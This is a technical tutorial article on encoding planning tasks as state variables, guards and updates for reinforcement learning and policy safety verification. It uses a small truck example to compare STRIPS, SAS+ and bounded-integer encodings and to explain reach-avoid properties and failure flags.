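# Encoding planning tasks with state variables and safety flags for reinforcement learning

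## Planning tasks, policies and the truck example

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence that deals with choosing actions to get from a given situation to a desired one. Its usual test problems are stacking blocks, moving goods and directing robots. A planning program starts from a planning task, which describes what can vary in the world, which actions exist, when each action is possible and what it changes, how the world starts out, and what counts as success. Where a mistake could do damage, the task also includes a condition for what must never happen.

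A discrete task has a finite set of state variables, each a named quantity with a finite set of possible values. A state gives one value to every variable. *Formula Neural Networks as Action Policies in Safety-Critical Planning* (Putrich, Bauerschmidt et al., 2026) uses tasks of this form, with bounded integers as variables. Each action has a guard, a condition such as y ≤ 5 or x = y + 1 that a state must meet for the action to apply. Several of the paper's test problems involve a truck that moves along a line of locations and may slip on icy stretches. Each of these problems has at least 10^15 states, too many to examine one by one. A truck example with 50 states works the same way and is small enough to describe on a page.

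### The truck

The truck has two actions and three state variables. Its position x runs from 0 to 4, its fuel f runs from 0 to 4, and its crash flag c is 0 until the truck crashes and 1 afterwards. Each state is a triple (x, f, c), so there are 5 × 5 × 2 = 50 states.

| Action | Guard | Update |
|---|---|---|
| Drive | x ≤ 3, f ≥ 1, c = 0 | x goes up by 1, f goes down by 1 |
| Sprint | x ≤ 2, f ≥ 1, c = 0 | f goes down by 1; with probability 0.9, x goes up by 2; with probability 0.1, c becomes 1 |

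Any variable that an update leaves out keeps its value, so a truck that crashes stays where it was. Three formulas complete the task:

- Start: x = 0, f = 4, c = 0.
- Goal: x = 4 with c = 0.
- Failure: c = 1, or f = 0 with x ≤ 3.

The second half of the failure condition describes a truck that has run out of fuel short of the end of the line.

A run that uses only Drive is deterministic and passes through the states (0, 4, 0), (1, 3, 0), (2, 2, 0), (3, 1, 0), (4, 0, 0). The truck arrives with an empty tank, which is not a failure because the fuel clause also requires x ≤ 3.

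A run that uses only Sprint has three possible outcomes. With probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, both sprints succeed, and the truck passes through (2, 3, 0) and reaches the goal at (4, 2, 0) in half the steps, with two units of fuel left. With probability 0.1, the first sprint fails and the run ends at (0, 3, 1). With probability 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, the first sprint succeeds but the second fails, and the run ends at (2, 2, 1). The total probability of a crash is therefore 0.19.

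The 50 states divide into 5 goal states, 29 failure states (25 with c = 1, and 4 with an empty tank short of the goal) and 16 in which the truck can still move. Every move uses one unit of fuel, so a truck that keeps moving reaches a goal or failure state within four steps. A truck that begins in the start state cannot run out of fuel before the goal, since four units of fuel always cover four positions. The fuel clause matters for trucks that begin with less. For example, two Drives from (0, 2, 0) lead to the failure state (2, 0, 0), where the tank is empty.

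### Transition systems and Markov decision processes

Guards and updates define a transition system, a set of states joined by labelled arrows. An arrow labelled a runs from state s to state s′ if taking action a in s can produce s′. Three arrows leave the truck's start state. Drive leads to (1, 3, 0), and Sprint can lead to (2, 3, 0) or (0, 3, 1). The truck's full transition system has 40 arrows, all of which follow from the two rows of the table. A transition system is enough to work out what can happen, but working out how often it happens requires probabilities on the arrows.

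A Markov decision process (MDP) includes them, along with a reward. Sutton and Barto (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning*, the field's standard textbook, define a finite MDP by finite sets of states, actions and rewards and a function p(s′, r | s, a). It gives the probability that the next state is s′ and the next reward is r when the agent, the decision-maker, takes action a in state s. For each state and action, these probabilities add up to 1. In the truck example, Drive has a single arrow of weight 1 wherever it applies, and Sprint has two arrows with weights 0.9 and 0.1.

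The Markov assumption is that the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action. Sutton and Barto treat this as a requirement on the state, which must include everything about the past that affects the future. This requirement can be used to check any choice of variables. For example, if the truck's state left out f, a truck at x = 2 with fuel would be in the same state as a truck at x = 2 without fuel, although only the first can drive on.

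The reward is a single number that arrives after each step. What the agent tries to maximise is the expected value of the return, the sum of the rewards from the present onwards, usually with later rewards scaled down:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. According to Murphy's survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), it keeps the sum of rewards finite when a run has no end, and it favours reaching a reward sooner. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 counts as 0.86 if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 after 17. With γ = 0, the agent considers only the next reward. When every run is sure to end, as the truck's are, γ can be 1.

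A planning task as defined above has a goal formula and a failure formula but no rewards, so someone must turn these formulas into numerical rewards before an agent can learn from them. Sutton and Barto warn that a reward should express what the designer wants achieved, not how to achieve it. In their example, a chess program rewarded for capturing pieces might learn to capture pieces and lose the game.

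### Plans and policies

A plan is a fixed sequence of actions, such as "Drive, Drive, Drive, Drive". A policy is a function that maps each state to an action, such as "Drive wherever Drive is possible". If the initial state is known and every action has exactly one outcome, a plan is enough, because each later state can be worked out in advance.

When outcomes are uncertain, a fixed sequence of actions cannot respond to what actually happens. Sutton and Barto describe a robot that collects empty cans and whose battery charge is either high or low. Searching on a high charge may leave it high or reduce it to low. Searching on a low charge may run the battery flat, and then someone has to rescue the robot, which gives a reward of −3. The robot can recharge only when the charge is low, so the plan "search, recharge" fails if the charge is still high after the search. The plan "search, search"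 risks a flat battery. A policy with two entries, search on high and recharge on low, avoids both problems.

The truck is a milder case because its only unexpected outcome is a crash, after which no action applies. A fixed sequence of actions therefore does as well as a policy if the start never changes, but it can fail from a different start. For example, if the first sprint of the plan "Sprint, Sprint" succeeds from (1, 4, 0), the truck reaches x = 3, where the guard of Sprint no longer holds. The policy "Drive wherever possible" reaches the goal from every start with enough fuel. Putrich and colleagues use benchmarks in which both the start and the outcomes vary, and they expect one policy to serve for many runs.

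Even the small truck example allows 2^12 = 4,096 policies, because both actions apply in 12 of the 16 states where the truck can move. To compare policies, Putrich and colleagues use a reach-avoid property, which requires a policy to reach a goal state without first entering a failure state. They call a policy safe if none of its possible runs from a start state enters a failure state before a goal state. Under this definition, a single Sprint on a run from the start makes a policy unsafe, and would do so even if the chance of a crash were one in a million.

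A safe policy in this sense may never reach the goal, since a policy that loops forever is safe. The truck cannot loop forever because its fuel runs down, but other tasks allow it. On one of the largest benchmarks in that paper, with a truck on a two-way line, the trained policy reached the goal in 55% of sampled runs, failed in fewer than 1%, and did neither in more than 40%.

### Learning a policy from trial runs

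Machine learning is unnecessary for a task with 50 states. Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* explains that when the probabilities and rewards are known and the states fit in a table, dynamic programming can compute the best policy directly. It works out the value of each state from the values of the states that can follow it.

Reinforcement learning finds a policy from experience instead. The agent acts, observes the resulting state and reward, and adjusts its choices over many trial runs, or episodes. The survey *Deep Learning for Sequential Decision Making under Uncertainty* (2026) gives the usual reason for using it, which is that the transition probabilities, the costs or both are unknown. The survey sorts the methods by what they learn. Value-based methods estimate how good states or actions are and derive decisions from the estimates, policy-based methods adjust the policy itself, and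 actor–critic methods do both.

Encoded planning tasks don't fit that rationale well, because the person who wrote the guards and updates knows the model exactly. The tasks are difficult because of their size. All but three of the 26 benchmarks that Putrich and colleagues use have at least 10^8 states, and the largest has at least 10^45. Sutton and Barto give the example of Rubik's cube, where a person can know exactly how the puzzle works and still be unable to solve it. The encoding therefore serves as a simulator, from which the agent draws trial runs that visit a tiny fraction of the states. When training stops, the policy's behavior in all the other states is still unknown.

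Q-learning, which Watkins introduced in 1989, is the value-based method behind the neural-network policies in these benchmarks. Its basic form keeps a table with an entry Q(s, a) for each state and each action possible in it, which makes 28 entries for the truck. Each entry estimates the discounted reward the agent will receive if it takes a in s and acts as well as it can from then on. *Q-Learning* (Watkins and Dayan, 1992) gives the rule for updating an entry. After the agent takes a in s, receives reward r and reaches s′, the new entry is (1 − α) times the old entry plus α times (r + γ · the largest entry for s′). The learning rate α sets how far one experience moves the estimate. If all entries are zero, α is 0.1, and the can-collecting robot runs flat while searching on a low charge, the reward of −3 moves the entry for that choice from 0 to −0.3. The rule needs no transition probabilities,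 because likelier outcomes occur more often in the agent's experience. Watkins and Dayan proved that the entries converge to the correct values with probability 1 if rewards are bounded, the agent keeps trying every action in every state indefinitely, and the learning rates shrink at a suitable pace. The proof covers only tables. With 10^15 states, a neural network has to replace the table, and Watkins had already shown that convergence can then fail.

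### Encode, train, verify, repair

Researchers working on learned policies for such tasks first encode the task as variables, guards, updates and formulas. They then train a policy on runs that the encoding generates, verify the policy against the failure condition, and repair the decisions that turn out to be wrong. The later steps all rely on this encoding, so a mistake in it affects each of them.

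A trained policy can still be unsafe. On one of the largest one-way-line truck benchmarks, Putrich and colleagues report a neural policy that reached the goal in 69% of sampled runs and ended in a failure state in 30%. Sampling quickly exposes a policy this bad, but it cannot show that a better policy is safe, because the samples may miss a dangerous run. They therefore add a proof method after training.

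A failed proof does not fix the policy. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding* (2019) raises this objection to verification alone and instead pairs the learned policy with a backup policy. *Algorithms for Deciding the Safety of States in Fully Observable Non-deterministic Problems* (2026) describes a framework for finding the individual decisions at fault. It examines runs in which the learned policy fails and checks, at each state, whether some other policy could still have guaranteed that failure was avoided. A fault is a decision that can take the agent from a state where such a policy exists to one where none does.

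One truck policy sprints in the start state, (0, 4, 0), and drives everywhere else. One of its runs ends at (0, 3, 1). Driving from the start would have been safe, so the fault is the choice of Sprint in that state. If the policy chooses Drive there instead, every run from the start reaches the goal.

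## State variables and action operators

The truck's three variables are one way to encode its 50 states, and planning researchers have used others. STRIPS uses true-or-false propositions, while SAS+ uses variables that each take one value from a finite list. More recent work on learned policies uses bounded integers, with arithmetic in the guards and updates. All three encodings can describe the truck exactly, but they differ in how many operators they need and how many meaningless states they allow.

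### True/false propositions

STRIPS, the Stanford Research Institute Problem Solver, was a program that planned the movements of a robot that could push boxes and go through doorways. Nilsson and Fikes (1970) described it in a technical note, *STRIPS*, and Fikes and Nilsson (1971) published it under the same title. In the original program a state was a set of logical formulas, and a theorem prover decided whether an operator's precondition followed from them. Many later planners use a simpler version, propositional STRIPS, in which a state is the set of propositions that are true. An operator has a precondition, an add list of propositions it makes true, and a delete list of propositions it makes false.

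The truck needs 11 propositions: at-0 to at-4 for its position, fuel-0 to fuel-4 for its tank, and crashed. In the start state, at-0 and fuel-4 are true and the other nine are false. The first Drive from there is this operator:

- Precondition: at-0, fuel-4, not crashed
- Add list: at-1, fuel-3
- Delete list: at-0, fuel-4

(Versions of STRIPS that allow only positive preconditions need a twelfth proposition, intact, in place of "not crashed".) This operator covers only one combination of position and fuel. Drive applies in 16 combinations, so it needs 16 operators. Sprint applies in 12, with two outcomes in each, so it needs 24 more if each outcome has its own operator. The propositional encoding of the truck then has 40 operators, one for every arrow in its transition system.

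Eleven propositions allow 2^11 = 2,048 assignments of true and false. Only 50 describe a possible state of the truck, because exactly one of the five positions and exactly one of the five fuel levels must be true. The other 1,998 are impossible, such as those that place the truck in two positions at once or in none.

The gap widens quickly with the size of the task. Helmert (2009), in *Concise finite-domain representations for PDDL planning tasks*, gives an example with two parcels, three cars and a train. Its 35 propositions allow about 3.4 × 10^10 assignments, of which only 11,616 can occur.

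The impossible assignments cause problems only for some programs that use the encoding. As Helmert points out, a planner that searches forward from the start state never reaches them. Neither does a reinforcement learning agent that draws its trial runs from the encoding. Methods that reason about many states at once, such as those that turn the task into a logical formula for a solver, have to rule them out. Otherwise, a solver looking for a dangerous state could return one in which the truck is at both ends of the road.

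### Variables with several values

*Complexity Results for SAS+ Planning* (Bäckström and Nebel, 1995) defines a task by a set of variables, each with a finite domain of mutually exclusive values, so a state cannot place a truck in two locations at once. The truck needs a position variable with five values, a fuel variable with five and a crash variable with two, which reduces the number of possible assignments from 2,048 to 50.

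An operator in SAS+ has three parts. The pre-condition gives the old values of the variables that the operator changes, the post-condition gives their new values, and the prevail-condition gives the required values of variables that it doesn't change. For the first Drive, the pre-condition is x = 0 and f = 4, the post-condition is x = 1 and f = 3, and the prevail-condition is c = 0. Since each operator assigns fixed values, the truck still needs 40 operators.

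SAS+ also has an undefined value for variables that are unknown or do not matter. Bäckström and Nebel illustrate it with a coffee machine whose steam pressure is unknown at the start. A valid plan must heat the steam before brewing, even if the pressure is already high enough.

They give three reasons for preferring such variables to propositions. Many applications, especially the control of industrial processes, are easier to describe this way. Some restrictions that make planning easier are simple to state for multi-valued variables and would have been hard to spot in STRIPS. Finally, multi-valued variables are easier than propositions to extend to structured domains such as ranges of integers.

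Multi-valued variables also have simpler dependencies. A causal graph has an arrow from one variable to another if some operator needs a value of the first in order to change the second. Helmert (2011), in *The Fast Downward Planning System*, draws this graph for a delivery task like the one above. The graph is tangled when the task is described with 35 propositions. With multi-valued variables, the parcels depend on the vehicles and the vehicles depend on nothing, so a planner can choose the parcels' route first and work out the driving afterwards.

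### Grounding and mutually exclusive propositions

People usually write planning tasks in PDDL, the standard input language for planners, rather than writing out propositions or finite-domain variables by hand. PDDL describes actions with parameters, so one entry, such as "drive from p to q, with fuel falling from j to k", covers every Drive action in the truck example. Grounding replaces the parameters with objects and produces one operator for each combination of objects.

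If any object can fill any parameter, the number of operators is the number of objects raised to the power of the number of parameters. The truck has ten objects (five positions and five fuel levels) and the Drive entry has four parameters, so this gives 10^4 = 10,000 operators. If p and q must be positions and j and k must be fuel levels, 5^4 = 625 remain. If q must also come right after p, and k must be one less than j, 16 remain.

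Helmert's translator keeps only operators that pass a relaxed reachability test, which roughly assumes that facts stay true once they become true. The test is quick but can keep operators that are never usable. For example, it keeps all 16 versions of Drive, although a truck that starts at (0, 4, 0) can use only six of them.

Grounding produces only true/false propositions. To build variables with more than two values, the translator must find groups of mutually exclusive propositions, meaning that at most one proposition in each group can be true at a time. Proving this directly for every reachable state could be as hard as solving the task, so Helmert's method takes a candidate group and checks that no operator can increase the number of true propositions in it. If the group passes and exactly one of its propositions is true in the initial state, the propositions are mutually exclusive,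 and a single variable can record which of them is true.

In the truck example, every operator that adds a position also deletes one. The number of true positions starts at 1 and never rises, so the five position propositions become one variable. The fuel propositions become a second variable for the same reason.

The operator for a failed sprint adds the proposition crashed, which raises the count for a group containing only crashed. When a guess fails in this way, the method tries to repair it by including a proposition that the same operator deletes. A failed sprint deletes the old fuel level, so the method might try grouping crashed with the fuel levels. But the operator also adds the new fuel level, and a separate check rejects any operator that can add two members of a group at once. Crashed therefore remains a variable of its own.

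The repair works for parcels. When a truck unloads a parcel, the count of places where the parcel is located rises, because the parcel had been in the truck and at no place. Unloading also deletes the proposition that the parcel is in the truck, so adding these "in" propositions to the group stops the count from rising. Each parcel then gets a single variable for its whereabouts, which has 11 values in Helmert's example, seven for places and four for vehicles.

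These checks are conservative and may reject a group because of a state that can never occur, which adds some variables to the encoding but does not make it wrong. They are fast because they work on the actions before grounding. Helmert reports that this step took less than a second on every task from the international planning competitions. DISCOPLAN, a more general tool that also finds other kinds of regularities, ran for over 30 minutes on large airport tasks without finishing.

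### Bounded integers

Finite-domain variables treat the values 0 to 4 as five unrelated names. Bounded integers keep their order and allow arithmetic. This is the encoding that Vinzent, Sharma and Hoffmann, in *Neural Policy Safety Verification via Predicate Abstraction* (2023), use for proving learned policies safe. Each variable ranges over an interval of integers. Expressions are linear, of the form

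d₁·v₁ + … + dᵣ·vᵣ + c,

where the v's are variables and the d's and c are fixed integers. Constraints compare two expressions with ≤, = or ≥, and "and", "or" and "not" can combine them.

Arithmetic reduces the 40 truck operators to three, because "x goes up by 1" covers every position. It also shortens conditions that relate two variables. For example, a truck has enough fuel to drive the rest of the way exactly when x + f ≥ 4. Without arithmetic, the encoder would have to list the 15 pairs of position and fuel that satisfy this condition, or find an equivalent formula.

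| | Propositions | Finite-domain variables | Bounded integers |
|---|---|---|---|
| State variables | 11 | 3 | 3 |
| Possible assignments | 2,048 | 50 | 50 |
| Operators | 40 | 40 | 3 |

Expressions must be linear, so they cannot contain products of variables. A condition such as "load times distance is at most 20" must therefore be written out case by case. The restriction allows constraint solvers to handle the formulas well enough for the proofs.

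All of these encodings can represent states that are meaningful but unreachable. From the start state (0, 4, 0), the truck can reach only 13 of its 50 states, including the start. For example, it can never be at x = 1 with a full tank, because getting there uses a unit of fuel.

### Guard, label and update

Vinzent and colleagues define an encoding as a triple ⟨V, L, O⟩ of state variables, action labels and operators. Each operator is itself a triple (g, l, u). The guard g is a constraint on the variables, l is a label from L, and the update u gives an expression for each variable that the operator changes. The truck's three operators are:

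| Label | Guard | Update |
|---|---|---|
| Drive | x ≤ 3, f ≥ 1, c = 0 | x := x + 1, f := f − 1 |
| Sprint | x ≤ 2, f ≥ 1, c = 0 | x := x + 2, f := f − 1 |
| Sprint | x ≤ 2, f ≥ 1, c = 0 | f := f − 1, c := 1 |

An operator applies in a state s if s satisfies g. Evaluating the expressions of its update u in s gives the list of new values u(s), and writing these over the old values in s gives the state s[u(s)]. The transition system has an arrow labelled l from s to s′ exactly when some operator with label l applies in s and s′ = s[u(s)].

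In the start state s = (0, 4, 0), the update of Drive gives u(s) = {x ↦ 1, f ↦ 3}. Replacing the old values in s with these produces (1, 3, 0). The third operator gives {f ↦ 3, c ↦ 1} and produces the crash state (0, 3, 1), with the position unchanged.

All expressions use the old state, so the order of the assignments does not matter. An update with x := f and f := x swaps the two values. Guards also keep values within their ranges. Without the condition x ≤ 3, a Drive from the last position would set x to 5, which is outside its range.

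### What an operator leaves alone

Variables keep their values unless an update changes them. This rule is called the frame assumption, or the STRIPS assumption in Bäckström and Nebel's terminology. It addresses the frame problem, which is how to state everything that an action does not change.

Nilsson and Fikes listed only what an action changes and assumed that everything else stays true. They were reacting to an earlier problem solver by Cordell Green, which treated planning as pure theorem proving and needed a special axiom for each relation that an action left unchanged. For example, one axiom had to state that objects stay where they are when the robot moves. After each move in the search, Green's system might have to prove again that a given box was still in its place.

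If the truck example had 26 trucks, each with its own three variables and three operators, the task would have 78 variables and 78 operators. Each operator would change two variables and leave 76 alone, so writing out everything that stays the same would take 78 × 76 = 5,928 statements.

A drawback of the convention is that an accidental omission looks the same as a deliberate one. If the encoder forgets f := f − 1 in the third operator, the encoding is still well formed, but a failed sprint uses no fuel.

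Facts that follow from other facts need separate treatment. In one of Nilsson and Fikes's examples, the program infers from the positions of two boxes that they are next to each other. If the robot then moves one box, the program must delete this conclusion as well as the box's old position. They therefore required each derived fact to be stored with a record of the basic facts it came from. The planning tasks that Helmert translates instead use axioms, which are rules for recomputing derived values in each state. In the truck example, "out of fuel short of the end" can be a derived value, and no operator has to update it because it follows from x and f.

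### Conditional effects

In propositional STRIPS, an operator always adds and deletes the same propositions. ADL, a richer language on which the first version of PDDL was closely modelled, also allows conditional effects, which occur only if a further condition holds when the action begins.

With conditional effects, a single Drive operator can replace 16 in the propositional encoding of the truck, which otherwise needs one for each combination of position and fuel in which the truck can drive. Its precondition is "not at-4, not fuel-0, not crashed", and it has eight conditional effects. Four move the truck (if at-0 is true, delete it and add at-1, and so on) and four lower the fuel.

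The guard–label–update form has no conditional effects, but it can reproduce them with several operators that share a label. Suppose the road beyond x = 2 were steep and driving up it used two units of fuel. Drive would then have two operators, one with x ≠ 2 in its guard and the old update, and one with x = 2 and f ≥ 2 in its guard and the update f := f − 2. At most one can apply in any state, so the effect of driving depends on where the truck is.

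This translation can greatly increase the number of operators. An action with ten conditional effects whose conditions are independent may need 2^10 = 1,024 operators, one for each combination of true and false conditions.

### Why a policy chooses labels

Operators with the same label can also apply in the same state, as the two Sprint operators do. The label then has several possible outcomes, and the policy cannot choose which one happens. Vinzent and colleagues therefore define a policy as a function from states to labels. If a policy could choose operators, it could pick the sprint that succeeds and never crash.

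An earlier version of the encoding, in Vinzent and Hoffmann's *Neural Network Action Policy Verification via Predicate Abstraction*, lacked this separation. There, the policy chooses an action that already contains its guard and update, so each action has exactly one result in a given state. That version also has location variables besides the integers, because it describes a task as a network of automata, machines that move between a finite number of locations. The later version drops both features and treats a location as one more integer.

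### Probabilistic and non-deterministic outcomes

The three truck operators record that a sprint may succeed or crash, but not that it succeeds nine times in ten. Because they list possible outcomes without probabilities, the encoding is non-deterministic. A probabilistic encoding would also give the probability of each outcome.

Policies are often trained on one version of a task and verified on another. In two of Vinzent and colleagues' three test domains, stacking blocks and sliding numbered tiles, a move fails with some probability and adds to a running cost. They trained their policies with these probabilities, but for the safety proof they kept only the possible outcomes, which makes the proof a worst-case analysis.

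A worst-case proof holds whatever the probabilities are. If a sprint crashes 20% of the time instead of the assumed 10%, a policy proved safe is still safe. This is useful because an encoder is usually more certain about what can happen than about how often it happens. However, the proof holds only if the list of outcomes is complete.

A worst-case analysis cannot compare risks. From the start state, a policy that sprints once and then drives reaches the goal with probability 0.9, and one that sprints twice reaches it with probability 0.81. The analysis treats both policies the same because both can crash.

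The loss is worse when no safe choice exists. A truck in the state (2, 1, 0) is two positions from the goal with one unit of fuel. Drive takes it to (3, 0, 0), where it is out of fuel, so failure is certain. Sprint reaches the goal 90% of the time. Sprint is the better choice, but a test that checks only whether failure is possible treats the two as equal.

Dropping the probabilities also affects whether a policy counts as reaching its goal. Suppose a robot arm drops a block one time in ten and can always try again. With the probabilities, the chance of ten failures in a row is one in ten billion, and the arm eventually succeeds with probability 1. Without them, a run in which the arm drops the block forever is as possible as any other. An analysis must then either reject the policy or explicitly assume that an action repeated forever eventually produces each of its possible outcomes.

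### Turning a state into network input

A neural network takes a list of numbers, so a policy also needs a rule for converting a state into numbers. The networks that Vinzent and colleagues verify have one output for each label, and the policy chooses the label with the highest output. On the input side there are several options, which look like this for the state (2, 3, 0):

| Input | Numbers for (2, 3, 0) | Length |
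|---|---|---|
| Raw integers | 2, 3, 0 | 3 |
| Scaled integers | 0.5, 0.75, 0 | 3 |
| One-hot vectors | 0 0 1 0 0, 0 0 0 1 0, 0 | 11 |
| Conditions x ≤ 3, x ≤ 2, f ≥ 1, c = 0 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 4 |

Raw integers are short and keep the order of the values, but a variable that runs to 1,000 can dominate one that runs to 1, at least early in training. Dividing each variable by its maximum avoids this, but it brings neighbouring values of a large variable closer together and makes the meaning of an input depend on the variable's range. For example, an input of 0.5 means x = 2 on the truck's road but x = 4 on a road with positions 0 to 8.

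Integer inputs also make it harder for a network to react to one exact value. Many networks, including those that Vinzent and colleagues verify, are built from units that compute ReLU(z) = max(z, 0) on a weighted sum of their inputs. To detect that x is exactly 2, such a network can use three units:

ReLU(x − 1) − 2·ReLU(x − 2) + ReLU(x − 3)

This equals 1 at x = 2 and 0 at every other integer.

A one-hot vector has one input for each value of a variable. Exactly one input is 1, and the rest are 0. This makes exact values easy to detect, and for the truck it gives the same list of 11 truth values as the STRIPS encoding. But the vector doesn't encode the order of the values. The network has to learn separately that fuel levels 3 and 4 require similar behaviour, and it learns nothing about a level that did not appear in training. A variable with 1,000 values also needs 1,000 inputs.

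The truth values of conditions in the model are compact inputs, and they mark exactly where actions become possible or the goal and failure formulas change. The choice of inputs can also change how long a later safety proof takes. Unlike the other inputs, however, truth values can make different states look identical to the policy. The truck's four conditions sort its 50 states into only 12 groups. The states (0, 4, 0) and (2, 1, 0) fall into the same group, so a policy with these inputs must choose the same action in both, however long it is trained. Yet Drive is the safe choice in the first, and Sprint is the only way to reach the goal from the second. Adding x + f ≥ 4 as a fifth input separates the two states, but the encoder has to know that this condition matters, since it appears in no guard.

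All these inputs have a fixed length. If someone adds a second truck, the network no longer fits.

### Graphs for tasks of different sizes

A graph neural network avoids the fixed length by applying the same small functions to every node and edge of a graph, however many there are. Jeon, Shin and colleagues (2025) use one in *Scaling Up Without Fading Out* to train drone policies on grids of different sizes. Objects such as grid cells, drones and targets become nodes. A property of one object becomes a number on its node, a relation between two objects becomes an edge, and a fact about the whole situation becomes a number that all nodes share. In each round, the network updates the numbers on each node and edge using those of its neighbours. It then scores only the actions whose preconditions hold.

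In the truck example, the five positions and the truck would be nodes, with edges between neighbouring positions and an edge from the truck to its current position. A longer road would add nodes but need no new network weights.

The amount of computation depends on the number of edges. According to Jeon and colleagues, earlier methods usually connected every pair of objects, which becomes unworkable on grids of about 15 × 15 cells. Such a grid has 225 cells and therefore 225 × 224 = 50,400 directed edges. Jeon and colleagues instead link each cell only to its four neighbours, which gives at most 900 edges.

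With fewer edges, information travels more slowly. A node receives information from its neighbours in one round and from their neighbours in the next, and the network in this work has only two rounds. Information from further away has to come through the shared numbers or from inputs that the designers add. Jeon and colleagues give each node its offset, distance and angle to the goal. These inputs help with navigation but depend on the task having a geometry, so a policy for stacking blocks would need different ones.

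Graphs suit some tasks poorly. An edge joins only two objects, so it cannot represent a relation among three, and quantities such as fuel have to be stored as numbers on nodes, with the same problems of scale as before. Graph neural networks are also harder to verify. The prover that Vinzent and colleagues built in 2023 handled only ordinary layered networks with ReLU units, and they named support for graph neural networks as a major remaining step.

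### Small descriptions of very large tasks

The number of states is the product of the sizes of the variables' domains, while the length of the encoding grows roughly with their sum, so a short text can describe an enormous task. Each of the 26 trucks mentioned above has 50 states, so together they have 50^26, or about 1.5 × 10^44. Listing them all at a billion per second would take more than 10^27 years, but the description has only 78 variables and 78 operators, which fit on a few pages.

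A large task can be easy if its variables are independent. The 26 trucks do not interact, so a planner can plan for them one at a time. Difficulty comes from operators that make variables depend on one another. A binary counter is an extreme case. It has n variables, one for each binary digit, and one operator per variable. The operator for a given digit applies when that digit is 0 and all lower digits are 1, and it sets the digit to 1 and the lower ones to 0. Counting from all zeros to all ones takes 2^n − 1 steps. With 20 variables and 20 operators, the only plan has 1,048,575 steps.

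Plan existence is the problem of deciding whether any sequence of operators leads from the initial state to the goal. For propositional STRIPS, this problem is PSPACE-complete, which means that it belongs to the class PSPACE and is at least as hard as any other problem in it. PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with memory that grows polynomially with the length of the input, however long it takes. No known algorithm solves PSPACE-complete problems in polynomial time, and most researchers believe none exists.

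Memory is the smaller problem because a search need not store the whole plan. A program that always guessed the right operator would need to store only the current state and a step count. For the 20-digit counter, the state takes 20 digits and the count takes about as many. Savitch's theorem shows that a program that doesn't guess can manage with roughly the square of that memory.

Helmert notes that deciding whether a goal state can be reached remains PSPACE-complete with larger variable domains, axioms and conditional effects. A more convenient encoding makes tasks easier to write and often easier to solve in practice, but it doesn't change the worst-case complexity. Checking whether a failure state can be reached has the same form, with the failure formula in place of the goal.

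Bäckström and Nebel showed that a plan can be found in polynomial time if each operator changes only one variable and all prevail-conditions on a given variable require the same value. Without either restriction, the shortest plan may be exponentially long. The truck example violates both restrictions. Drive changes position and fuel, and any other action that uses up a resource while doing something else also changes more than one variable. A failed sprint leaves the position unchanged but can happen at x = 0, 1 or 2, so its operators have three different prevail-conditions on x.

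STRIPS planning still raises open questions even when each operator has only one precondition and one effect. *Intermediate Results on the Complexity of STRIPS_1^1* (2026) uses a solver on small instances of this version to test whether every solvable instance has a short solution.

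## Marking unsafe states

Putrich and colleagues write a reach-avoid property as a triple ⟨φ₀, φG, φF⟩ of linear constraints over the state variables, which define the start, goal and failure states. A policy is safe unless it can lead from a start state to a failure state without first passing through a goal state.

Under this definition, a goal state prevents a failure at sₙ only if it comes before sₙ, so a state that satisfies both φG and φF counts as a failure. What happens after the first goal state does not matter, so the goal formula should describe a state in which it is all right to stop. If the truck had a speed and the goal were only x = 4, a policy that arrived at full speed and hit the depot wall one step later would count as safe.

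The truck's limited fuel rules out policies that cycle forever, but adding a third action, Wait, with the guard c = 0 and an empty update, would allow one. If the policy always waits, its only run from the start repeats (0, 4, 0) forever. This policy is safe because it never enters a failure state, but it never delivers anything. Putrich and colleagues report a trained policy that failed in fewer than 1% of sampled runs and reached the goal in 0% on a two-way-line benchmark with at least 10^45 states.

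Control engineers often require a system both to reach a goal and to avoid unsafe states. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) defines a reach property, under which every trajectory from the initial set eventually enters the goal set, and an avoid property, under which every trajectory stays out of the unsafe states at each step of a fixed horizon. A safe policy, as Putrich and colleagues define it, only has to avoid unsafe states, but it must do so indefinitely.

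### A formula over existing variables

The truck's fuel clause, f = 0 with x ≤ 3, is the simplest way to mark danger. It adds no variables or states, and no operator has to update it. A clause like this works whenever the variables' current values determine whether a state is dangerous.

An encoder can also move such a formula into the guards. In *Two Constraint Compilation Methods for Lifted Planning*, Mantenoglou, Bonassi and colleagues (2025) turn rules about plans into ordinary planning tasks. One of their compilers handles rules of the form "φ must always hold" by regression, which means working out what must be true before an action for φ to be true after it. The compiler then adds that condition to the action's guard. For the truck, φ would be "f ≥ 1 or x = 4". Drive raises x by 1 and lowers f by 1, so φ holds afterwards exactly when f ≥ 2 or x = 3 beforehand. Adding this condition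 to Drive's guard prevents the truck from emptying its tank before it reaches x = 4.

Mantenoglou and colleagues work with actions that have one outcome. When an action has several possible outcomes, the guard has to cover all of them, so a rule that c must always be 0 would remove Sprint from the truck altogether. A truck at (2, 1, 0) would then have no action left. It would be stuck two positions from the goal, in a state that no formula marks as a failure, although Sprint would have succeeded nine times in ten. A failure formula keeps the risky action in the model, so its risk can still be measured.

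### Flags for danger that depends on history

A formula over x and f cannot mark a crash, because a truck that has crashed and one that has not can have the same position and fuel. If the truck drives twice from the start, it is at x = 2 with two units of fuel. If it instead sprints successfully and then crashes on a second sprint, it ends with the same values. The encoding therefore needs the extra variable c to satisfy the Markov assumption.

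A flag of this kind has one operator that sets it and none that clears it. An encoder can check that nothing clears it by searching the updates for c := 0. If an operator such as Repair did clear the flag, c would record whether the truck is damaged now, not whether it has ever crashed. That may be the right meaning for some tasks, but the final state of a run with a crash and a repair would then show no sign of either.

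A flag doubles the number of states, from 25 to 50 for the truck. It also adds a condition to any guard that should stop applying once the flag is set.

### Counters

Some incidents are acceptable once or twice. Suppose a failed sprint only scraped the truck, and the owner accepted one scrape per trip. The flag would become a counter c with the values 0, 1 and 2, and the failure formula would be c = 2. The truck would then have 5 × 5 × 3 = 75 states. In general, a limit of K incidents needs K + 2 values, because all counts above the limit can share one value. A flag is the case K = 0.

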